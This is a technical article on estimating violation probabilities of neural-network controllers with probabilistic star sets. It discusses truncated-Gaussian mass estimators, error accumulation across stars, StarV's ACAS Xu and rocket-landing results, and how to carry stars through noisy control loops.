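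Evenly spread points give a more accurate average than random ones. Ten values of w₁ at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 give an average within 0.2% of the true mass. Quasi-random sequences extend this idea to cubes with many dimensions. The error shrinks like 1/√N with N random points, and like 1/N up to a power of ln N with quasi-random points. Botev's experiments use the fractional parts of multiples of the square roots of prime numbers, and repeat the calculation with 12 random shifts of the points. The spread of the 12 averages gives an estimate of the error.

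The order of the rows also affects how widely the products vary. If the example starts with z₁ − z₂/2 ≥ 0, the products range from 0 to 0.0232 instead, with the same average. Finding the best order is itself intractable, but Genz and Frank Bretz devised a heuristic that usually finds a good one.

### Minimax tilting

Sequential conditioning samples each variable without regard to later constraints. With many variables, most draws of the early ones can leave so little room for the rest that their products are almost zero, while a small set of rarely sampled points accounts for most of the probability. Botev warns that the sample variance can then be very small even though the true variance is huge. In that case, the estimate is far too low, and its reported error is too small to reveal the problem.

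Botev's remedy is a form of importance sampling, which draws points from a more convenient distribution and corrects for the change with weights. Each xᵢ comes from a Gaussian with mean sᵢ instead of 0, truncated to the same interval as before. The weight of a draw is the product, over all i, of

exp(sᵢ²/2 − sᵢxᵢ) × [Φ(bᵢ − sᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ − sᵢ)].

The expected weight equals the mass for any choice of shifts, and with all shifts at zero the method reduces to Genz's. Minimax tilting chooses the shifts that minimize the largest possible weight. The logarithm of the weight is concave in x and convex in s, so this is a saddle-point problem with a unique solution. A standard equation solver can usually find it by setting the derivatives with respect to x and s to zero. Otherwise, a constrained convex solver finds it.

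For the example, the solution is s₁ = −0.73 and s₂ = 0. The shift makes smaller values of x₁ more likely, and these leave more room for x₂. The largest weight is 0.0114, at x₁ = 1.84, and the smallest is 0.0100, so the weight from a single draw is within about 12% of the true mass.

Tilting's advantage over sequential conditioning grows in the tails and with the number of variables. One of Botev's test problems has five variables, as many as the ACAS Xu networks have inputs, and a probability of 2.45 × 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 points, the estimated relative error was 0.08% for sequential conditioning and 0.002% for tilting, so either would be adequate. Botev also tried 100 variables with random correlation matrices. For the event that every variable is at least 1, the median errors were 26% for sequential conditioning and 0.077% for tilting. For the less extreme event that every variable is at least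 −1/2, they were 1.00% and 0.17%. Tilting took about 20% longer.

Botev proves that, under certain conditions on the covariance matrix, the relative error of tilting goes to zero as the region moves further into the tail, whereas that of sequential conditioning can grow without limit. No such result holds as the number of variables grows, but Botev's experiments suggest that tilting is generally reliable up to about 100 variables.

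### More constraints than variables

Botev assumes that the rows of C are linearly independent, so C cannot have more rows than variables. The formulas for sequential conditioning above rely on the same assumption. A starting box with a lower and an upper limit on each of k variables satisfies it with k rows, the maximum, because each pair of limits forms one row. The first split adds another row and violates the assumption. After 40 splits, a star with five predicate variables can have 45 rows.

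If C has more rows than columns, the covariance matrix CCᵀ is singular and its Cholesky factor T has zeros on the diagonal, so the formula for aᵢ, which divides by Tᵢᵢ, divides by zero. Standard software has the same difficulty. The routines described in *The TruncatedNormal*, a guide to the R package of that name, take a covariance matrix and a lower and upper limit for each variable. Using such an interface for a star requires treating the entries of Cz as the variables and supplying the singular matrix CCᵀ.

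Removing redundant rows only partly helps. A linear program can find constraints that the others already imply, and there may be many of these after repeated splits. But k independent rows with two limits each can describe only a box or a sheared box. In standard variables, the car's collision region is the triangle defined by 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 6, z₁ ≤ 3 and z₂ ≤ 3. None of these three constraints is redundant, yet their rows cannot be independent because there are only two variables.

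Sequential conditioning can still work when several rows limit the same variable, if each step intersects the intervals that the relevant rows permit. In the two-input example, restoring z₁ ≤ 3 changes the second interval to [x₁/2, 3], and the average product falls from 0.01133 to the correct 0.01124. For the car, sampling z₁ first and then intersecting the limits on z₂ gives an interval from the larger of −3 and 6 − 2z₁ up to 3. This interval is empty when z₁ < 1.5, which happens in 93% of draws if z₁ ranges over [−3, 3]. These draws count as zero, so the average remains correct but converges more slowly. A linear program for the smallest z₁ in the triangle returns 1.5, and sampling z₁ from [1.5, 3] avoids the empty intervals.

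Gessner and colleagues use a different method that needs no rank condition. They expect at least as many constraints as variables, because with fewer one can integrate some variables out in closed form. The method moves all the constraints outward until about half of a standard Gaussian sample satisfies them. It then samples from this larger region, tightens the constraints until about half of the new sample satisfies them, and repeats this until it reaches the star. The star's mass is the product of the conditional probabilities. A second run with fresh samples estimates these probabilities, because reusing the samples that determined the regions would bias the result.

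To sample inside a region, the method draws an ellipse through the current point and a random Gaussian vector, computes where the ellipse crosses the constraints, and picks a random point on the part inside. Every point it picks lands in the region, however small the region is. A star with probability 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 33 halvings. With 10,000 independent draws per halving, the relative standard error would be about 6%, but consecutive points are correlated, so the real error is larger. With plain sampling, all 330,000 draws would almost certainly miss the star.

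### StarV's estimator

Tran's version of the standard form matches Botev's, except that it allows C any number of rows and states no rank condition. The StarV tool paper does not name the integration routine or its tolerance, or explain how the tool handles stars with more constraints than variables. Ecosyste.ms' *V2A2 / StarV*, a listing of the tool's code repository, lists the scientific library SciPy as a dependency but no package dedicated to truncated Gaussians. This suggests that StarV either calls SciPy for the integration or contains its own implementation.

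The choice matters because the available routines control accuracy in different ways. SciPy's function for multivariate Gaussian probabilities has default absolute and relative tolerances of 10⁻⁵, as a copy of its code in Farmonaut's *scipy multivariate t* shows. It also rejects singular covariance matrices unless the user permits them. The functions in Botev's own toolbox, whose manual is on a University of New South Wales website, take a number of samples instead of a tolerance.

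One of StarV's published results provides a partial check of the estimator's accuracy. For ACAS Xu network 1-7, the total mass of the 500 unsafe stars matches the input probability to six decimal places, as it should, so the 500 errors sum to at most about one millionth. This is good evidence that the estimator is accurate for stars with an average mass of 0.002, but it does not show how accurate the estimator is for stars with much less mass.

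### Comparison with plain sampling

Plain sampling draws inputs from the Gaussian, runs the network on each and counts the violations. It needs no stars, so the rank of C and the number of branches are irrelevant. If the true probability is p, the relative standard error after N runs is

√((1 − p)/(Np)).

At p = 9 × 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10% requires about 1.1 × 10⁷ runs, and 1% requires 1.1 × 10⁹. The number of runs is inversely proportional to p, so plain sampling is practical for common failures but needs far more runs when failures are rare.

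For network 1-6 and property 2, StarV's estimate is 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, the sum over 80,621 unsafe stars. Tran and colleagues also ran 10 million plain samples, which at that rate should have produced about 91 violations. They report a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to 4 violations. If StarV's estimate were right and the samples came from the same distribution, the probability of so few violations would be about 10⁻³³. Chance cannot account for the gap, and the paper does not explain it. Perhaps the two calculations used different input distributions or unsafe regions. Numerical error could also be the cause. The unsafe stars have an average estimated mass of only 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an average overestimate of about that size per star would be enough.

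### How errors add up over many stars

Suppose a calculation adds the estimated masses of 80,000 stars, each with an absolute error of at most 10⁻⁵. The total error can be as large as 0.8, which is useless for a probability. The routine could also return zero for every star. If each star had a mass of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, all 80,000 answers would be well within tolerance, and the estimated probability of failure would be zero.

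Adding a relative tolerance does not help if the routine stops once it meets either tolerance. With both set to 10⁻⁵, the absolute tolerance is always easier to meet, because no probability exceeds 1. An absolute tolerance would have to be about 10⁻¹¹ for each of the 80,000 stars to guarantee a total of 9 × 10⁻⁶ to within 10%.

A relative tolerance without an absolute one avoids this problem. If every estimate is within 1% of its star's mass, the sum is within 1% of the total, however many stars there are and however unequal their masses:

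|Σ(m̂ᵢ − mᵢ)| ≤ Σ 0.01mᵢ = 0.01 Σmᵢ,

where m̂ᵢ is the estimate of the mass mᵢ.

These are worst cases, in which all the errors have the same sign. Independent random errors with mean zero partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. With a standard error of 1% for each of 80,000 equally large stars, the total would have a relative standard error of 0.0035%. With an absolute standard error of 10⁻⁵ for each star, the total would have an absolute standard error of 0.0028, still about 300 times the probability in question. If a program uses the same sample points for every star, the errors can be correlated and may then cancel less. Rounding negative estimates up to zero also introduces a bias that grows with the number of stars.

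### Standard errors, confidence intervals and guaranteed bounds

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if one repeated the calculation with new random points. For an average of N independent weights, it is S/√N, where S is their sample standard deviation. It can be misleading when the sample misses rare violations. With p = 9 × 10⁻⁶, 10,000 plain samples have a 91% chance of containing no violation. In that case, both the estimate and its standard error are zero.

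A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, meets this standard only approximately, and it fails when S is misleading. Better intervals exist for counts of rare events. With one of these, four violations in 10 million runs give a 95% interval from about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes StarV's estimate.

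Minimax tilting also allows an interval that does not depend on S. All its weights lie between 0 and a known maximum M, so Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of bounded random variables, applies. The average of N independent weights is within ε of the mass with probability at least 95% if

N ≥ ln(40) M²/(2ε²).

In the two-row example, where M = 0.0114, reaching 1% accuracy takes about 19,000 draws. The interval is conservative, but in some of Botev's experiments its width was of the same order of magnitude as the usual interval's.

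Adding up the 95% confidence intervals for single stars does not give a 95% interval for the total, because about 4,000 of 80,000 such intervals would be expected to miss the true probability. To be 95% confident that all of them hold at once, one can divide the permitted 5% error equally among the stars, which widens each interval from ±1.96 to about ±5 standard errors. These wider intervals rely even more on the normal approximation, particularly in its extreme tails.

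A guaranteed bound is certain to hold, except for any rounding errors the computation doesn't control. Minimax tilting gives an upper bound without sampling, because the mass is the expected weight and so cannot exceed the largest weight. In the example, this bound is 0.0114, less than 1% above the true value. Botev also derives a lower bound by approximating the truncated Gaussian with a product of one-dimensional distributions. The two bounds were 2.4505 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ in the test problem with five variables, and differed by a factor of 2.5 in another problem with 100 variables.

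Guaranteed bounds for any number of stars can be added to bound the total. Botev's bounds require independent rows, but dropping constraints until the remaining rows are independent still gives an upper bound, because it only enlarges the region. This bound may be loose. In the car example, keeping only the wall's constraint gives 0.0036 for a region whose mass is 0.0026. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for a network's probability of being safe.

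StarV's exact analysis also gives a lower and an upper bound, and for network 1-6 both are 9.07123 × 10⁻⁶. The bounds are equal because the analysis discards no stars. Neither includes a margin for the error in estimating the masses.

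## Bounds on the violation probability of a network

A star that StarV's approximate analysis discards may or may not contain violations, so its probability mass counts towards the upper bound on the violation probability but not the lower bound.

### Filtering

The user chooses a filtering threshold, for example 10⁻⁵. The analysis then works through the network one layer at a time:

1. It applies the layer's weights and biases to every star and splits the stars at neurons whose input changes sign.
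2. It estimates the mass of each resulting branch.
3. It discards the branches with masses below the threshold and adds their masses to a running total, D.
4. It passes the other branches to the next layer.

After the output layer, the analysis intersects each remaining star with the unsafe region and adds up the masses of these intersections to get U, the total unsafe mass found. The threshold applies to whole stars, so an unsafe part counts towards U even if its mass is far below the threshold.

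Filtering saves time because one star in an early layer can have thousands of descendants in later layers, and discarding it removes them all. Filtering also limits the number of stars after any layer, regardless of how many neurons the network has. The stars' probability masses sum to at most the input probability p, so if each mass is at least 10⁻⁵, there can be at most 100,000 stars.

However, filtering requires computing a probability mass for every branch in every layer, whereas an exact analysis requires one only for each unsafe output star. Tran and colleagues warn that this extra computation can be substantial.

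### The four reported numbers

StarV gives two pairs of bounds:

| StarV's label | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US-Prob-LB | U | Lower bound for the truncated input |
| US-Prob-UB | U + D | Upper bound for the truncated input |
| US-Prob-Min | U | Lower bound for the full Gaussian |
| US-Prob-Max | U + D + (1 − p) | Upper bound for the full Gaussian |

The first pair bounds the probability that the input lies within the starting constraints and the network violates the property. The lower bound treats all discarded stars as safe, and the upper bound treats them as unsafe. Dividing both by p gives bounds on the conditional probability of a violation.

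The second pair of bounds also covers inputs outside the starting constraints. Their total probability is the tail mass, 1 − p, and the analysis never runs the network on them. Anywhere from none to all of them could cause violations, so the lower bound stays at U and the upper bound increases by the tail mass.

For example, the two-input network from earlier has four branches, with masses of 0.351, 0.351, 0.146 and 0.146, and an output is unsafe when y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 1. A threshold of 0.2 discards the two smaller branches, so D = 0.293. Of the remaining two, only the branch with both neurons active contains violations, and U = 0.0112. The lower bound is therefore 0.0112 for both the truncated input and the full Gaussian, while the upper bounds are 0.304 and 0.309, respectively. The true probabilities are 0.0193 for the truncated input and 0.0201 for the full Gaussian.

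These formulas give guaranteed bounds only if U, D and p are exact, and StarV estimates U and D numerically.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of an aircraft and an intruder, and five outputs, which are scores for the possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is issued. Property 2 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft, and a network violates it if "clear of conflict" gets the highest score. Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder directly ahead, and a network violates them if "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score.

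Each property gives ranges for the inputs but no probability distribution over them, so StarV's experiments assume one. As Goubault and Putot (2024) describe in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, each input is an independent Gaussian centred on the middle of its range, with the limits three standard deviations away. The resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the networks would fail in flight, because real encounters may not follow this distribution.

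Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on 16 cores in about 24 hours. Single queries took between five seconds and two hours. They published these six results:

| Property and network | Threshold | Output stars | Unsafe stars | U | U + D | U + D + (1 − p) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1-6 | 0 | 376,352 | 80,621 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0134354 | 1,287 |
| 2, 1-6 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,874 | 2,662 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0538327 | 0.067259 | 228 |
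| 3, 1-7 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.986574 | 0.986574 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 3, 1-7 | 10⁻⁵ | 190 | 190 | 0.984972 | 0.985307 | 0.998733 | 6.6 |
| 4, 1-9 | 0 | 471 | 471 | 0.989244 | 0.989244 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 4, 1-9 | 10⁻⁵ | 142 | 142 | 0.989244 | 0.989244 | 1 | 5.4 |

The formulas reproduce the last of the three probability columns. For properties 2 and 3, p is 0.9973⁵ = 0.986574, so the tail mass is 0.013426. Adding this to the two upper bounds for property 2 gives 0.013435 and 0.067259, which match the table. For property 4, p is 0.9973⁴ = 0.989244 because that property fixes one input, the intruder's relative heading.

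For network 1-6, filtering made the analysis 5.6 times faster, but the upper bound became about 5,900 times the exact analysis's estimate. The discarded mass D is 0.0538. Each discarded star had a mass below 10⁻⁵, so there were more than 5,000 of them. The two lower bounds differ by 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, so only about one ten-thousandth of the discarded mass was unsafe. An upper bound close to 9 × 10⁻⁶ would require a much lower threshold, because D could be no larger than that bound.

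Filtering is more useful when violations are common. Goubault and Putot list results that StarV's developers published in 2023 for nine networks and property 2. For network 3-1, the exact analysis took 1,086 seconds and gave a probability of 0.0445, while filtering at 10⁻⁵ took 203 seconds and gave bounds of 0.0305 and 0.0726. For network 3-6, filtering cut the time from 5,224 to 452 seconds and gave bounds of 0.0208 and 0.1069, compared with an exact probability of 0.0336. In the fastest query, on property 3, filtering increased the time from 3.6 to 4.7 seconds.

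Li and colleagues present StarV's results as probabilities of safety and include the tail mass. For network 2-2, for example, their lower bound on safety is 0.8925, which is 1 minus the sum of the tail mass and the 2023 upper bound on the violation probability, 0.094. Their entry for network 1-6 seems to contain an error. Its upper bound on safety, 0.997192, implies a violation probability of at least 0.0028, but the 2023 lower bound was 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, a thousand times smaller.

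### Exact results outside the filtered bounds

The exact probability should always lie between U and U + D. For property 3 on network 1-7, however, the exact analysis gives 0.986574, which is above the filtered upper bound of 0.985307.

The masses of safe, unsafe and discarded stars must add up to p. All the stars that reached the output were unsafe, so U + D should equal 0.986574. The reported sum is 0.00127 too small. Either the estimated masses are too low or the total leaves out some discarded stars. Tran and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

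The gaps were larger in 2023. For the same query, the exact analysis gave 0.976871, below the filtered bounds of 0.9801 and 0.9804. For property 4 on network 1-9, it gave 0.989244, above the filtered bounds of 0.9796 and 0.98. The exact results for property 2 were inside the filtered bounds for all nine networks, but those intervals were much wider, so errors of this size would be harder to notice.

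Writing the upper bound as p − S, where S is the total mass of the parts found to be safe, would avoid the problem for property 3. This equals U + D when the masses are exact but can differ when they are estimated, and it needs no estimates for the discarded stars. On network 1-7, S is zero, so the upper bound would be p, which has a closed form for independent inputs. But p − S is not a guaranteed bound either unless S is computed exactly or replaced by a guaranteed lower bound.

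### The disagreement with plain sampling

For property 3, dividing StarV's exact violation probability by p made it agree with plain sampling. The same division works for property 4, where StarV's probability equals p, so the result is 1, and every sample was a violation.

This correction does not help for property 2 on network 1-6. StarV's estimate predicts 91 violations in the 10 million samples without the correction and 92 with it, but only four occurred.

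Sampling from the full Gaussian would not explain the low count, because inputs within the limits would still cause violations at a rate of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, and inputs outside them could only add more. The discrepancy also does not depend on the tiniest stars that the exact analysis keeps. At the filtered lower bound of 3.88 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of violations is 39, and the probability of seeing four or fewer would be about 10⁻¹².

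StarV's estimates for this query also vary. The 2023 result was 1.87 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the 2025 one. When Goubault and Putot reran some of the 2023 analyses on their own computer, the exact analysis for this query gave 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ with eight cores, 6.76 × 10⁻⁶ with four and 7.22 × 10⁻⁶ with one. The number of cores should not affect the stars the network produces or their true masses, so this variation points to errors in the estimated masses. It also means the method is far too imprecise to justify the six digits in the published figure of 9.07123 × 10⁻⁶.

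Even so, the lowest of these five estimates is 17 times the sampled frequency. No published test shows whether the gap comes from numerical error or from a mismatch between the two calculations.

A larger sample would at least show which figure is right. A billion inputs should produce about 9,000 violations if StarV's estimate is correct, and about 400 if the sampled frequency is. The original 10 million samples took 223 seconds, so a billion would take about six hours at the same speed. Networks with more frequent violations can be checked with fewer samples. On network 3-1, 10 million samples should contain about 445,000 violations if the 2023 estimate is right, enough to measure the probability with a standard error of about 0.15% of its value.

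### Results on rocket landing

StarV's developers also tested the method on two networks that control a simulated rocket landing on a platform at sea. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and takes nine inputs: the rocket's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its tilt and rate of rotation, and the three previous commands. The outputs are the main engine's thrust and angle φ, and the thrust F of the side thrusters.

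Property 1 applies when the rocket is tilted between 6° and 20° to the right and rotating further that way, and the previous commands for φ and F were zero or negative. The network must then make φ or F negative to counter the tilt, so the unsafe region, where both are zero or positive, is the intersection of two half-spaces. Property 2 is the corresponding rule for tilting to the left.

The table combines the 2023 results, as Goubault and Putot list them, with a later run in which Li and colleagues raised the threshold to 10⁻³. The last column gives the width of the interval for the full Gaussian, so it includes the tail mass.

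| Network and property | Exact result | Seconds | Bounds at threshold 10⁻⁵ | Seconds | Width at threshold 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, property 1 | 7.98 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,904 | 4.15 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0675 | 1,159 | 0.715 |
| 0, property 2 | 0 | 13,133 | 0 to 0.1053 | 2,216 | 0.832 |
| 1, property 1 | 8.68 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,164 | 0 to 0.0536 | 1,230 | 0.554 |
| 1, property 2 | 0 | 1,496 | 0 to 0.0162 | 449 | 0.357 |

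Star sets could have a large advantage over sampling when violations are as rare as in the exact results for property 1, because the exact analysis finds the unsafe regions however small they are. At a violation probability of 8 × 10⁻⁸, 10 million samples would contain no violations about 45% of the time. Estimating this probability with a relative standard error of 10% would take more than a billion samples.

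For property 2, the exact results of zero could mean either that there were no unsafe stars or that the estimator returned zero for stars with very small masses, so they do not by themselves prove that the networks are safe. The number of unsafe stars would show which explanation is correct, but the published comparison lists only probabilities.

Filtering at 10⁻⁵ was three to six times faster than exact analysis, but its upper bounds were again far above the exact results. At 10⁻³ the intervals are almost useless. The interval for network 0 and property 2 spans 83% of the range from 0 to 1. If all nine inputs varied independently and were cut off at three standard deviations, the tail mass would be only 0.024, so most of this width comes from discarded stars. At most 1,000 stars can meet the threshold at each layer, and much of this network's probability is evidently in stars below it.

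### Violations outside the starting box

An exact analysis of the truncated input can give a failure probability of zero even though the probability under the full Gaussian is positive. This happens in the two-input network with the unsafe region that Goubault and Putot use, y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2.

The input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. When both hidden neurons are active, y₁ = −2x₂, so a violation requires x₂ ≥ 1. When only the second is active, a violation requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≤ x₂, so x₂ must again be at least 1. The other two activation patterns produce no violations. The only violating inputs in the box are therefore on the line segment from (1, 1) to (2, 1), on its upper edge.

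This segment has probability mass zero, so the probability of a violation within the box is zero, even though a yes-or-no analysis correctly classifies the network as unsafe. With no discarded stars, the four bounds are 0, 0, 0 and 0.0054, where the last is the tail mass.

Without the limits on the inputs, violations occur whenever x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. In terms of the standard Gaussian variables α₁ and α₂, these conditions are α₂ ≥ 3 and α₁ ≥ 3 − α₂/2. Their probability is

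∫ φ(t) Φ(t/2 − 3) dt from t = 3 to ∞, which is 1.20 × 10⁻⁴.

This lies between StarV's bounds for the full Gaussian, but the upper bound is 45 times too high because it counts the entire tail as unsafe.

Goubault and Putot's analysis illustrates another way to treat the tail. With each Gaussian input divided into 1,000 intervals, they obtain a probability between 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for y₁ ≤ −2, which in this network is equivalent to a violation. This range excludes both zero and 1.20 × 10⁻⁴, but it is consistent with a distribution that moves values outside the box to its nearest edge instead of removing them. Under that distribution, x₂ equals 1 with probability 0.00135 and x₁ is at least 1 with probability 0.0668, so a violation has probability 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. Readings from a sensor that reports its maximum for all larger values would have such a distribution.

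Widening the box gives much tighter bounds for the full Gaussian. If the limits are 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, the tail mass falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the violation mass inside the box rises to 1.19 × 10⁻⁴. The violation probability under the full Gaussian is then between 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.33 × 10⁻⁴. This network still has only four branches, but in a larger network a wider box can cross more of the boundaries where neurons change sign and so increase the number of stars.

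Widening the box makes sense only if the safety rule also applies to the added inputs. For ACAS Xu, the input limits are part of the properties. An encounter with a closer or faster intruder than property 2 describes cannot violate that property, whatever the network advises. The tail mass in StarV's upper bound for the full Gaussian therefore does not represent possible violations of property 2.

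## Carrying probabilistic stars around a control loop

To follow a control loop, the analysis must at every time step combine each output star of the network with the states that led to it.

### One closed-loop step

Suppose the states at step k form the ProbStar c + Vα, and leave out the disturbance for now. Passing this star through the network produces one or more branches. On each branch, the control is

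u(k) = c_u + V_uα,

with the same α as the state, because splitting only adds constraints. The next state is therefore

x(k+1) = A(c + Vα) + B(c_u + V_uα) = (Ac + Bc_u) + (AV + BV_u)α.

For each branch, the set of next states is another ProbStar, with centre Ac + Bc_u, basis matrix AV + BV_u and the constraints of the branch. Tran and colleagues derived this rule for ordinary stars in their 2019 work on emergency braking. The branch's constraints select exactly the states for which the network computes this control, so the result never pairs a state with a control that the network would not compute for it. As in an affine layer of the network, the probability mass of each branch does not change, so the masses of all branches still add up to the input probability.

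In the braking system, the state consists of the distance d to an obstacle and the car's speed v, and one step lasts 1/15 of a second:

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)/15

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)/15

One of the starting sets has distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. As a star, d = 97.25 + 0.25α₁ and v = 25.35 + 0.15α₂, with both variables between −1 and 1. Suppose that on some branch the network brakes harder when the car is faster, with u = −3 − 0.3α₂. Then

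d(1) = 95.56 + 0.25α₁ − 0.01α₂

v(1) = 25.15 + 0.13α₂.

The range of speeds has narrowed from ±0.15 to ±0.13. An analysis that used only the separate ranges of v and u would have to include the case where the fastest car brakes the least. It would get ±0.17, which would wrongly suggest that the controller spreads the speeds out.

### Treating state and control as independent

This error accumulates, as a loop with a single state variable shows:

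x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5 max(0, x(k)), with −3 ≤ x(0) ≤ 3.

The controller halves positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged. After ten steps, the true range is −3 to 0.003. If the analysis treats state and control as independent sets, the control can be anything from −1.5 to 0 at every step, whatever the state, and the computed range after ten steps is −18 to 3. The upper end stays at 3 because the analysis always allows the largest state to occur with zero control.

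Treating the state and the control as independent also gives wrong probabilities. If x(0) is an untruncated standard Gaussian, x(1) is at least 1 only when x(0) is at least 2, which has probability 0.023. Drawing the state and the control independently from their own distributions would give 0.124.

The braking system has two networks in sequence, which makes the relation between variables harder to preserve. The controller turns distance and speed into a brake force, and a second network turns that force and the speed into an acceleration. The older polyhedron method failed here because it could not preserve the relation between brake force and speed. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, its errors grew rapidly after two steps, as did those of an interval method.

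A faster star method replaces all the stars after each step with the smallest box around them. It took 104 seconds for 50 steps, compared with 831 seconds for the exact analysis, and its error was almost zero for the first 45 steps. ProbStars cannot use this method because the box contains states that the loop never reaches, and its coordinates are new variables that have ranges but no distribution.

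### Uncertain starts and fresh noise

A control loop can be random because its exact starting state is unknown or because new disturbances arrive as it runs. For example, a car's initial speed may be uncertain by 1 m/s, and gusts of wind may push it as it drives. The uncertain start needs only one random draw, while the gusts need a new draw at every step. When only the start is uncertain, the same predicate variables describe every later state, so their number stays fixed however long the loop runs.

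The published descriptions of StarV place the randomness in the starting set. In the tool paper, Tran and colleagues describe truncated Gaussian inputs and linear plants. Tran's slides give probabilities for a cruise-control loop conditional on the initial set X₀. Neither source describes a disturbance drawn afresh at each step. The code may still handle one, but a user should not assume that StarV's probabilities include such noise.

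The US National Science Foundation lists an algebra of ProbStars among the expected results of a project on complex autonomous systems. The algebra would include the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another. Adding independent noise to a state is a sum of this kind that also accounts for the distributions.

Even a tool that accepts only random starting states can analyse a loop with noise if the user enlarges the plant. The trick is to put all N future disturbances into the starting state, in a queue r₁, …, r_N, and let them move up one place per step:

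x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Er₁(k)

rᵢ(k+1) = rᵢ₊₁(k) for i < N, and r_N(k+1) = 0.

At the start, rᵢ holds w(i − 1). The enlarged plant is still linear, and the controller reads only x. The drawback is size, since a plant with six state variables and one disturbance grows to 56 state variables over 50 steps.

### Adding noise to a star

The same result follows more economically from adding predicate variables when they are needed. Write the disturbance at step k as its own ProbStar,

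w(k) = c_w + V_wβ, with C_wβ ≤ d_w and β ~ N(μ_w, Σ_w),

where β is independent of α. If a branch has the constraints Cα ≤ d, the next state is

x(k+1) = (Ac + Bc_u + Ec_w) + [AV + BV_u, EV_w](α, β).

The basis matrix gains one column for each entry of β. The constraints on α and β sit side by side, and so do their means. The joint covariance matrix is block-diagonal:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| α | Σ | 0 |
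| β | 0 | Σ_w |

The zeros mean that the new noise is independent of everything before it, so the mass of the new star is the mass of the branch times the mass of the noise star. This product rule holds only until the next split. The next neuron's input usually depends on both α and β, so a split adds a constraint involving both, and computing the mass then requires a joint integral.

Each step needs new noise variables, because reusing the old ones would make every disturbance identical. In the loop x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k), where w has standard deviation 0.5, the sum of 30 independent disturbances has a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 15 for 30 copies of the same disturbance.

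Sensor noise works in almost the same way. Its variables enter the network's input star but not the star of the true state. They reach the state one step later through the control, when B multiplies the extra columns of V_u. If the noise is correlated across time steps, one can either fill in the zero blocks of the covariance matrix or add to the plant a small linear filter that turns independent draws into correlated noise.

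### A noisy loop by hand

Adding noise to the earlier loop gives

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5 max(0, x(k)) + w(k),

where x(0) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each w(k) has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be independent standard Gaussians, with x(0) = α₁, w(0) = 0.5α₂ and w(1) = 0.5α₃.

The ReLU splits the starting star at α₁ = 0 into halves of mass 0.5. Where x(0) is positive, the controller halves it, so x(1) = 0.5α₁ + 0.5α₂. Where x(0) is negative, x(1) = α₁ + 0.5α₂. Both expressions can have either sign, so the ReLU splits both stars again at the next step:

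| x(0) | x(1) | Constraints | x(2) | Mass before truncation | Mass after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | α₁ ≥ 0, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 | 0.25α₁ + 0.25α₂ + 0.5α₃ | 0.375 | 0.372 |
| positive | negative | α₁ ≥ 0, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5α₁ + 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₃ | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| negative | positive | α₁ ≤ 0, α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5α₁ + 0.25α₂ + 0.5α₃ | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| negative | negative | α₁ ≤ 0, α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ 0 | α₁ + 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₃ | 0.426 | 0.423 |

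The constraints involve only α₁ and α₂, so each untruncated mass is again the angle of a wedge divided by 360°. The angles are 135°, 45°, 26.6° and 153.4°. The last column truncates all three variables at three standard deviations, and its entries add to 0.992. The state changes from positive to negative more often than from negative to positive because the controller moves positive states closer to zero, where the noise can more easily push them across.

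Suppose that x(2) ≤ −2 is a failure. Integrating over the four branches gives a failure probability of 0.0514 before truncation, of which 0.0511 comes from the branch that is negative at both earlier steps. The probability that x(2) ≥ 2 is only 0.0005, because the controller pulls positive states back towards zero.

Truncating the Gaussian reduces the probability mass of the failures to about 0.049. The discarded tails have a mass of 0.008, so the failure probability under the full Gaussian is between 0.049 and 0.057. The true value, 0.0514, lies within these bounds.

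### How the cost grows

Without noise, this loop never has more than two branches, because each state keeps its sign and no split occurs after the first step. With noise, every branch splits at every step, since the state can always come close enough to zero for the next disturbance to change its sign. There are four branches after two splits, about a million after 20 and about a billion after 30. This controller has a single neuron. If a larger network produced ten branches from every star, it would reach a million in six steps.

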